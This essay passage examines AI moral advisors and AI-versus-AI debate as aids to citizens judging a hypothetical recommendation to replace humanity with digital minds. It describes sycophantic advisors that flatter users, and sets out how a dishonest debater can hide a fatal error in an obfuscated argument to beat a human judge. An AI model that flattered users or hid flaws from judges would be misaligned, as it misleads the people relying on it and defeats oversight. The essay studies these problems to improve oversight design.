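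A strict valve would also be inconvenient, because the advisor could read only the parts of the 100-million-word inquiry that the citizen gave it. A better rule for public questions might let it read the whole published inquiry and any published criticism, require it to list what it had read, and forbid private instructions from the government or the developer.

### When the advisor speaks up

An advisor could wait for its user to consult it or interrupt her when it noticed a problem. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026), a self-described rough research note, covers both possibilities. Its "reflection scaffolding" is a Socratic coach for people thinking through a difficult situation. The coach does most of its thinking off-screen and lets the user do most of the talking, then asks questions or pushes back where that seems likely to help.

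The "guardian angels" in the same note run all the time on top of email, chat and documents, watching for things the user might seriously regret. Depending on how serious the problem looks, they might do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. A user could also let them alert someone she trusts. Forethought thinks none of this is obviously out of reach, but that people would find a guardian angel annoying unless it was very reliable.

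If the citizen was about to vote after reading only a one-page summary, reflection scaffolding would not help unless she opened it. A guardian angel could ask, without being opened, whether she had noticed that the summary never discusses lives barely worth living. Unprompted help matters because Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain most from reflection are among the least likely to seek it, because their beliefs are fixed. But people who avoid reflection may not install a guardian angel either.

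Interruptions are also riskier on moral questions. Forethought wants guardian angels to detect "hot" states such as fatigue and hurry, in which people choose badly. An advisor could mistake horror at the end of humanity for one of these states and tell the citizen to wait until she felt calmer, even though her horror might be the correct moral response. Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices, and a user might not be able to tell which kind she had. For a public decision, it might be safer if advisors interrupted only to point out unexamined premises, and did so equally for supporters and opponents of World B.

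### One conversation done well and done badly

An advisor that combined the better options might handle World B as follows. The citizen gives it the report and says that a world without people appals her. The advisor recalculates the comparison under different assumptions, a function Forethought includes in another of its sketches. It finds that the ranking depends mainly on the critical level. It then explains that the report counts every life above zero in full, and asks what she thinks of that.

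She thinks a life barely worth living should count for less, and suggests a critical level of 1. The advisor tells her that World B would still win, by 10 trillion to 790 billion, and that the level would have to exceed about 1.92 to change the result. She is tempted to say 2, but the advisor asks her to imagine a child whose life would have a welfare of 1.5 and whose birth would affect nobody else. She is no longer sure, because a critical level of 2 implies that the birth would make the world worse even though the child's life would be good for the child.

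The advisor then asks whether she would accept World B if the digital minds had excellent lives, with a welfare of 50. Even with a critical level of 5, World B would then be worth 450 trillion against World A's 750 billion. She would still reject it, so the critical level can't be her main reason. After some more questions she decides that what she minds is people being replaced. It would trouble her less if everyone freely chose not to have children and died of old age. The advisor searches the inquiry and finds nothing about how World B comes to have no humans in it. It drafts an objection, which she edits and sends:

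> The recommendation depends on counting every life above zero in full. If lives count only above a level of about 2, World A is better. I would like to see your argument for a lower level. The report also does not explain what happens to the people alive today, or why replacing them is not morally bad. I would object to World B for that reason even if the digital minds had excellent lives.

The citizen can now state the premise the conclusion depends on, as the first of the five tests requires. She is also less certain about critical levels than when she began, and the letter doesn't overstate her beliefs.

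Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A sycophantic advisor might begin by praising her moral seriousness. When she suggests a critical level of 1, it might call this a devastating objection and write three paragraphs about it, though an official could easily reply that World B still ranks higher at that level. Because the advisor never asks her about digital minds with excellent lives, she doesn't discover that her real objection is to replacement.

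Her neighbour likes World B and uses the same advisor, which praises him for not being prejudiced in favour of his own species. Both finish their conversations more confident and might well recommend the advisor to their friends, though neither has learned anything that could have changed their mind.

### How much current advisors flatter, and what it does

An AI advisor could plausibly end up just agreeing with its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science* in 2026, found that chatbots were on average 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In Reddit posts about personal conflicts, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the cases where the human consensus did not. The models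 also often affirmed harmful or illegal behaviour, according to Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work.

The researchers also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that they became 25 percent more convinced, and 10 percent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, than people who used a model that did not affirm them.

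These results concern quarrels in which the user has a personal stake and gives the model only one side. A citizen asking about World B has less to excuse, so flattery might be milder or affect her less. Newer models may also flatter less than the ones in the study. But the participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, which gives companies a reason to keep building them. If citizens could choose their own advisors, many might choose one that rarely challenged them.

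An advisor can help its user by disagreeing with her, even if she remains just as confident in her view. The citizen in the good conversation might still be as sure that World B is wrong but have a much better reason for thinking so, provided she gives the advisor's challenges a fair hearing.

*How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* reports four preregistered studies with 2,061 participants. People were more receptive to messages against their own views on potentially polarising issues when the messages came from AI instead of a human. They saw the AI source as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that AI messages could help change attitudes and reduce hostility towards the other side.

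This receptiveness is useful to a testing advisor, but it would be just as useful to a company that wanted to steer people towards World B, because users who see little intent to persuade have less reason to be on guard.

A bad advisor might also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which participants could answer or decline six questions about small visual details in films. They declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time with access to a model. In a replication, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, while those with access to AI answered 9.2 percent correctly.

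The drop in accuracy is little evidence of what would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. The change in people's willingness to answer is more relevant to ratification. "I don't know" is a reasonable response to a question about the critical level, and a public that could no longer give that answer would be less likely to send a recommendation back for further work. However, a question about the colour of a team's uniform in a film is very different from one about the value of a digital life, so the effect may not be the same size.

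Forethought suggests judging these tools by what users think after careful reflection, not by their immediate reactions. That would help, but someone whose advisor has flattered her for months may still approve of it even after reflection. A public body could check more directly by posing as two citizens, one who favors World B and one who opposes it, and seeing whether the advisor mentions the zero critical level to both.

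### Whether people would lose moral skill

Even an honest advisor might weaken the abilities people need to contest a conclusion. People who stop exercising their own judgement can lose moral skill, which is called moral deskilling. Giubilini and colleagues argue that advisors that give complete judgements remove chances to develop moral reasoning. They use the term "moral deskilling" for a different risk in their own proposal, that iSAGE's portrait of a user could make her doubt her ability to understand herself. An environmentalist who learns that she has fallen short of her ideals might give up on them. If moral understanding comes with practice, as Hills thinks, both kinds of loss could leave citizens less able to contest later conclusions reached by AI.

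People are already handing some of this practice over to AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as authorities on subjective personal questions. They analysed 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. It ranged from asking the model for beliefs and normative judgements to letting it make decisions. A further 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people showed similar trends. Many of the donors hadn't realised how often they used models this way, and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis.

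This is evidence of reliance, but it doesn't establish that anyone's moral judgement got worse. Some of these people might otherwise have consulted a horoscope or a friend with poor judgement, or not thought about the question at all. The donors' lack of awareness is still a problem for advisors, because people can't easily correct a habit they don't know they have.

Defenders of questioning advisors can reply that a well-designed advisor would build skill instead of eroding it. O'Neill and colleagues describe a training role, in which the system prepares its user before she faces a decision. It could help her practise recognising other people's emotions and noticing the features of a situation that she considers morally important, and it could give her unfamiliar cases to think through. Before a referendum on World B, for example, it might ask her to compare two small towns with different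 populations and levels of welfare, then gradually increase the populations. The advisor in the good conversation did some of this when it asked about the child with a welfare of 1.5.

The reply is plausible, but it needs a test that lasts longer than one conversation. Researchers could give one group an advisor that asks questions, another group an advisor that supplies answers, and a third group no advisor. After several months, they could take the advisors away and ask everyone to find the deciding premise in a new moral report. If the people who had the questioning advisor did best, the case for training would be much stronger. If they did well only while they had the advisor, they would still depend on it to notice what a report left out.

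## Running a debate between AI systems

In a debate, a second AI system wins if the judge accepts its objection, so it has a reason to look for what a report leaves out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A panel of citizens could use the same procedure to judge a moral conclusion.

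### The protocol and the claim behind it

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

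Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday, with one debater proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, formed as each debater looks for the strongest point available, instead of reviewing every fact about both places. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, even if she can't evaluate the moves.

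The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't, and each may reveal one pixel to her. The honest debater points out the cat's green eye. The liar says the animal is a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below that spot, and the liar now has to invent something else that fits the rest of the picture. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

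The 2018 paper expresses the hope that, if the claim is true, AI systems trained on many debates will find honesty to be the best strategy. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the earlier paper mentions the zero-sum game without formally analysing it. The hope matters because the original plan was to use debate in training, so that after enough practice a system could answer questions without a debate each time. A citizens' panel would instead watch one exchange about one conclusion. If training had not made the debaters honest and skilled, that exchange could easily mislead the panel.

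### Why a limited judge could settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast, simple computer program and asked which questions it could settle.

A judge working alone can settle only the questions it can answer itself. If an AI system supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. A second AI system lets the judge settle whether there is a move that works against every reply, because the opponent will produce the reply that defeats a bad move. Each further exchange lets the judge settle questions with another layer of moves and replies. If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, then with perfect play the judge can settle every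 problem in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that this class is larger than the class of problems with easily checked answers.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. The judge can't count them, but the rules require the debater to split its total, so it claims 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,962 above. The judge checks that these add up. The opponent, which knows the real figures, says the second figure is wrong, and the debater must split it the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

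Debaters can treat an argument whose steps follow in sequence the same way. Suppose the recommendation of World B rests on a calculation with 1,024 steps. One debater defends the result and the other challenges it. The defender states the result after step 512. The challenger picks the first half of the calculation if it disputes that result, and the second half if it doesn't. The defender then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and the challenger chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds one step remains for the judge to examine. A calculation a thousand times longer would need about ten more rounds.

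The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which half contains the error. It also assumes that the judge decides the last step correctly. The argument must break into pieces that make sense on their own, and the debaters must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. In practice, the debaters should also be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve all of it.

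### An error that neither side can find

Of these assumptions, the one about the challenger is the most likely to fail. If each of the 1,024 steps independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the calculation contains at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64 percent. The challenger might be sure that the result is wrong, perhaps because another method gives a different answer, but not know where the error is. If there is one faulty step and the challenger guesses at every round, it will reach that step in one debate out of 1,024, and the defender of the false conclusion will win the rest.

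Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). In tests with people debating and judging physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. To do this, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has many plausible falsehoods to build on. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying.

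They also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing what they are. A liar claims that the number has no factors below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but working out which would take a calculation too slow for any existing computer. Here the honest debater might still persuade the judge that the liar's argument is a trick. That was harder to do with the physics arguments, because the honest ones were also long and a single mistake could upset them. In one honest argument they mapped, the two sides' probabilities for any single step were never further apart than about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a step to favour the honest side.

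Part of the difficulty is that an expert's reason for believing something can differ greatly from any argument a layperson could check. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built up over many cases. An AI system that had become very good at ethics might do the same. It might recognise that an argument for World B was wrong but be unable to find the faulty step in a plain-language version of it.

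Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain sound unless many of its parts are wrong. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Letting the challenger give odds

One attempted fix is to require fuller arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, so they can no longer focus on a small part of it.

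*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the zooming in but changes the challenger's job. One AI system, the prover, breaks its conclusion into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward, which is larger the further off the estimate was. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities as the standard.

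Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that the estimate is too low. The prover is probably right, because nine of the ten are true, but its reward is small because the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same with that subclaim's own ten supporting claims, the next error is about one point. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is therefore gains almost nothing from hiding it. An honest prover can do better against a dishonest estimator that gives low odds to claims the prover knows to be true, because it can pursue the worst estimate until the estimator contradicts itself or a human check exposes it.

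This repair requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a stability number, *ρ*, such that if the chance of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*. When two thirds of the studies of a drug favour it, and the conclusion is that a majority do, *ρ* is 4. When a conclusion needs every one of 1,024 steps to hold, *ρ* is 1,024. A prover with a correct but unstable argument can therefore lose. This is safer than letting such arguments win, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false arguments with a hidden flaw.

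The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. This may be enough for training, where a model that answers nearly every question correctly is a success. It is less reassuring for a country about to vote on World B, because that question could be one of the exceptions.

Debate could also require a lot of computation. In the proof, the upper bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The theory is still changing. Three of the current authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the first version, and a corrected version appeared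 in July 2026.

### How much human judgement a debate needs

If debates took up too much of people's time, few citizens could judge one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the number is at most

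log₂(*s*) + 3

In a debate over a computation with 1,024 steps, the judge reads only 13 bits. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the challenger names one that it disputes. The judge reads ten bits to identify that step, one for its claimed result, and two for its inputs. For a question a million bits long, about 20 bits would be enough. The judge can't decide with many fewer, because any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input requires reading at least about log₂(*n*) bits.

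These figures assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the flaw. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculated how much worse the figures get when it can't. In their protocol, the challenger can show that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, so it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

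Suppose a claim is established if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one of them at random will expose a false statement at least a quarter of the time. If the defender says that only 50 support it, being wrong about one paper could reverse the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find the error.

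Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate is at least 1 in *ρ*^*d*. Suppose the defender relies on 99 sources, each of which rests on another 99 pieces of evidence, and two thirds support the conclusion at both levels. That makes 9,801 pieces of evidence, but one debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false conclusion, and 47 debates would raise that to about 95 percent. Debate works badly for the chain of 1,024 steps. Halving the chain gives a *ρ* of 2 in each of ten rounds, so the chance is 1 in 1,024, and debate saves the panel no work compared with reading every step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to how human judges think is through questions put to them.

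So the same chain could take 13 bits of checking or more than a thousand separate checks, depending on whether the challenger can find the flaw. A government that wanted a debatable report could ask the AI system for many separate considerations instead of one long deduction. These would have to be independent of each other. If fifty arguments for World B all counted every life above zero in full, they would all fail if that assumption was wrong, however robust they looked together.

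### When the last step is a value judgement

The case of the two worlds is easy by these standards. The debater for World A could immediately challenge the zero critical level, which the other debater would have to defend. Within a few exchanges, the judge would only have to decide whether adding a being with a welfare of 2 makes the world better, because there would be no calculation left to check or hidden photograph to reveal.

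In the formal theory, the human judge is an "oracle" that answers basic questions, and a debate succeeds if it reaches the conclusion those answers imply. This works well for prime numbers because the judge can get the basic question right. But suppose one citizen thinks a life at 2 adds value and her neighbour thinks it doesn't. A perfectly run debate could lead her to World B and him to World A, and the theory would count both as successes. It guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the judge's answers, so if those answers are morally mistaken, a good debate will carry the mistake into its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the use of human value judgements as an open problem and ask how many a debate would require.

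Irving and colleagues admit that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, since people might hold on to mistaken moral feelings. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. A reader commenting on *Debate update* was more pessimistic, arguing that the most heated disputes are between nearly consistent worldviews, so each side can answer any contradiction with another of its own beliefs. Another reader replied that all arguments rest on unproven assumptions.

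On this view, a debate can locate a moral disagreement but can't settle it. Locating it would still help, because a judge who learned that her verdict depended on the critical level could pass the test of understanding and challenge a value instead of a welfare estimate.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which offers judges something firmer than their first reaction, and argues that debate suits it. A person starts with her intuitions about particular cases, looks for a principle that accounts for them, and tests it on similar cases. When the principle conflicts with an intuition, she revises one or the other. In the essay's example, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone may think it right to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong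 to push a man in front of it to save the five. She might explain this by saying that it is wrong to use a person as a mere means. Then she learns that her reaction to pushing the man could be an evolved aversion to hurting someone at close range, and has to decide whether to keep the principle. But her wish to save the greater number might also have an evolutionary explanation, so she can't drop every belief that has one.

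Two debaters could take a judge through the same process. The debater for World A describes a choice between 1,000 people with a welfare of 80 each and 50,000 people with a welfare of 2 each. Totalism favours the second group by 100,000 to 80,000. The judge finds this unacceptable and leans towards a critical level of 5. The debater for World B then asks her to compare adding 20 people with mildly good lives, at 4 each, with adding one person with a miserable life, at −10. With a critical level of 5, the 20 people score −20 and the miserable person scores −15, so she would have to say that adding the miserable person is better, which she also finds unacceptable.

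She could lower the critical level to 1 so that the 20 people count as an improvement, but World B would still beat World A. She must accept one of these unwelcome results, find a different principle, or decide that her objection to World B was never about the critical level.

This is progress, so debate can still help once it reaches a value judgement. The debaters have shown the judge that she can't keep all her beliefs, which she probably didn't know, but not that another careful judge would give up the same one. The essay warns against expecting people to converge on a single morality. Judges can therefore use reflective equilibrium as a standard for their own verdicts, but they can't use it to settle a disagreement when both sides have met it.

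Reflective equilibrium also fits the protocol rather awkwardly, because halving an argument narrows the dispute to one point, while a person seeking equilibrium has to weigh many cases together and may revise any of them. Irving and colleagues recognise a similar problem for any judgement that combines several lines of evidence. Barnes and Christiano's rules partly address this by letting the debaters also argue, in each round, about which answer is better given everything said so far. Their judges choose the better answer rather than the true one because truth is often ambiguous. In a moral debate, though, asking which answer is better would bring the judge's values into every round.

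Debaters should also be able to say that a question has no established answer. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by admitting ignorance if it could justify that answer, but they warn that debates would be useless if debaters could always win this way. On moral questions, they might be able to nearly every time. A panel could instead ask for conditional conclusions, such as "World B is better if the critical level is below about 1.92", and have the judges record their views on the critical level separately. The debaters could then settle the arithmetic without seeming to answer the moral question as well.

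### Turns, sides, length and replies

Anyone organising a debate about World B would first have to decide the speaking order. If the debaters alternate, one of them always responds to the other's latest point. Speaking order affected the results of a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two AI players revealed parts of images of handwritten digits to a simple image-recognition program. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 81.5 percent of games when it moved second and 67.4 percent when it moved first. When the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest player won 90.4 percent moving second and 87.4 percent moving first. Recognising digits is very different from arguing about morality, but the results suggest that debaters should state their positions at the start and keep to them.

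Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier research had found that alternating turns can favour the second speaker. With simultaneous turns, however, neither side can answer a point until the next round. Another option is to hold the debate twice with the speaking order reversed, but this doubles the judge's reading. For a citizens' panel, simultaneous turns seem the better default as long as there are enough rounds for replies.

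Deciding whether to assign sides or let the debaters choose them is harder. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose, so that no debater has to lie or earns a reward specifically for fooling people. But two systems that had learned from similar material could easily both choose World B, and the panel would then hear no case against it. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a position and required it to argue consistently for the broader view behind it. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards giving the same answer in different words.

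When a moral question has no agreed answer, assigning sides to the AI systems is probably better than letting them choose, because a citizen needs to hear the strongest case for each side. The organisers should tell her that they assigned the sides, so that she doesn't take a debater's confidence as evidence. They could also ask each system beforehand which side it would have chosen and publish the answer.

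Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words to keep the judges' attention. Most people could read the full 600 words in under three minutes. That might be enough to bring out the critical level, but it is hardly enough to test it against several cases. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion is still going back and forth at the end, the debate was too short or the method isn't working. They also favour short individual statements, which leave less room for manipulation. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters help decide the length by deducting a small part of a debater's score for continuing. The debate ends if neither debater will accept the deduction.

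Under the 2018 protocol, a debater can win by defeating one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves the others unanswered. In a debating competition, it would lose credit for leaving them unanswered. Without this rule, a liar could overwhelm its opponent with claims, but Irving and colleagues worry that a judge will still believe a debater's moving point after that debater has lost on another. The rule could also be unfair in a moral debate, because an opponent of World B might defend her critical level badly and still be right that replacing humanity is wrong. The panel should therefore apply the rule only to points that a debater says its conclusion depends on.

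Each side also needs a way to establish what the other meant. The debater for World B might describe a welfare of 2 as "a life worth living" when defending the total, then say it meant only "slightly better than nothing" when someone asks whether people would choose such a life. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and it has no access to anything said in the debate since. If its explanation differs from the debater's current one, the opponent can quote both to the judge.

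## How well human judges do after watching AI debates

Rules about turns and sides matter only if people decide better after watching a debate than before. The early evidence came from reading tests in which the judge couldn't see the text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a passage, while a judge relied on their arguments and the excerpts they revealed. Mester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, reports that judges did significantly better this way than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI debaters in 2024. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges tasks such as mathematics and coding with nothing hidden, and debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. In the reading tests, debaters had been able to help by supplying text the judge couldn't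 see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Debaters could help a citizen in the same way by quoting from the 100-million-word inquiry behind World B, but she couldn't learn from a quotation whether the critical level is 0 or 5.

### People with firm beliefs about COVID-19

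Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people in the United States who already had strong views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

Each judge read a claim, such as that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and said whether it was true. After three rounds with GPT-4o, the judge answered again. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides and cited sources. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a side that the researchers had picked, which was the right one about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, and the percentages of correct answers were:

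| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points more accurate. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant, p = 0.2). The similar gains are encouraging for a public debate, which would lose credibility if it helped only one group.

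The published abstract also covers climate change and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects. The advantage was presumably smaller on climate, since it was about 10 points overall on COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues don't break down the climate result in the abstract.

The comparison with consultancy is less reliable than it appears from these figures, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two methods at random. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. The gain from before to after a debate doesn't depend on this comparison, though less careful people might have gained less.

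The consultancy sessions also show that a single AI advisor can strongly influence judges. According to the published figures, judges chose the right answer about 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

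By these figures, a consultant would have to be right about 70 percent of the time for its judges to do as well as the debate judges. A citizen whose advisor was more reliable than that might do better listening to the advisor alone. Elasky and colleagues similarly criticize such comparisons because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not have chosen is artificially weak. On a factual question, someone could check the advisor's record and decide whether to hold a debate. Nobody has such a record for the critical level, so the better reason for debate there is that the citizen doesn't need to know beforehand which AI system to trust.

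Debate also gave judges a more realistic sense of how much they knew. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where judges talked to a single AI, their scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always saying "50 percent." The most confident judges were still overconfident after debates.

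### People judging unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on ten technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

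Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half began with the wrong general belief. They then all chose between two more specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. After the debate or consultancy, they answered the specific question again.

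Among the 92 people who only watched a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3 percent) to 53 (57.6 percent, p = .028). Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, the number who were right went from 41 (51.3 percent) to 39 (48.8 percent), with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The consultancy group still became about 16 points more confident, compared with about 10 for the debate group.

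The difference in how people changed their minds is better evidence for debate than the difference in final scores. A gap between 53 out of 92 and 39 out of 80 could easily arise by chance, and the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The 95 percent interval for the final score of 57.6 percent runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing at random.

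Another 232 people watched the same kind of debate before going on to a group discussion. When they are included, 157 of 324 people (about 48 percent) were right before the debate and 190 (about 59 percent) were right when it ended. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but it is harder to explain by chance and closer to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

People who started with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, while those who started with the right one went from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, a debate can make mistaken citizens much more accurate and still leave them wrong more often than not.

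In another version, 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after, but the final score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group's final score was close to that of people who answered the question they had seen debated. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the study can't establish this. This uncertainty matters for the test of understanding, in which a citizen applies what she has learned to a changed case.

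The answer key may also be wrong in places. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them. A well-informed person might dispute one of the general statements counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

### Voting helped more than discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups would judge better than individuals. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people who had watched debates into 72 groups of three, so the members never spoke to one another. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

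Simple voting did about as well as arithmetic would predict. If three people judge independently and each is right 59 percent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 63 percent of the time. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little more because people who felt sure after a debate were right more often, but the two kinds of vote differed by only two groups out of 72.

Discussing the debate did not improve judges' accuracy. In one version, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, while their average confidence rose by about 5 points. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI systems arguing for opposite answers, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

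Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A copy in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer, whether or not its own was right. Panels of seven judges with different underlying models and personas improved during discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. A citizens' panel would be more varied than copies of one model, but it would still be prudent to record each member's verdict and confidence privately before anyone speaks.

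### Whether an AI advisor could judge for its user

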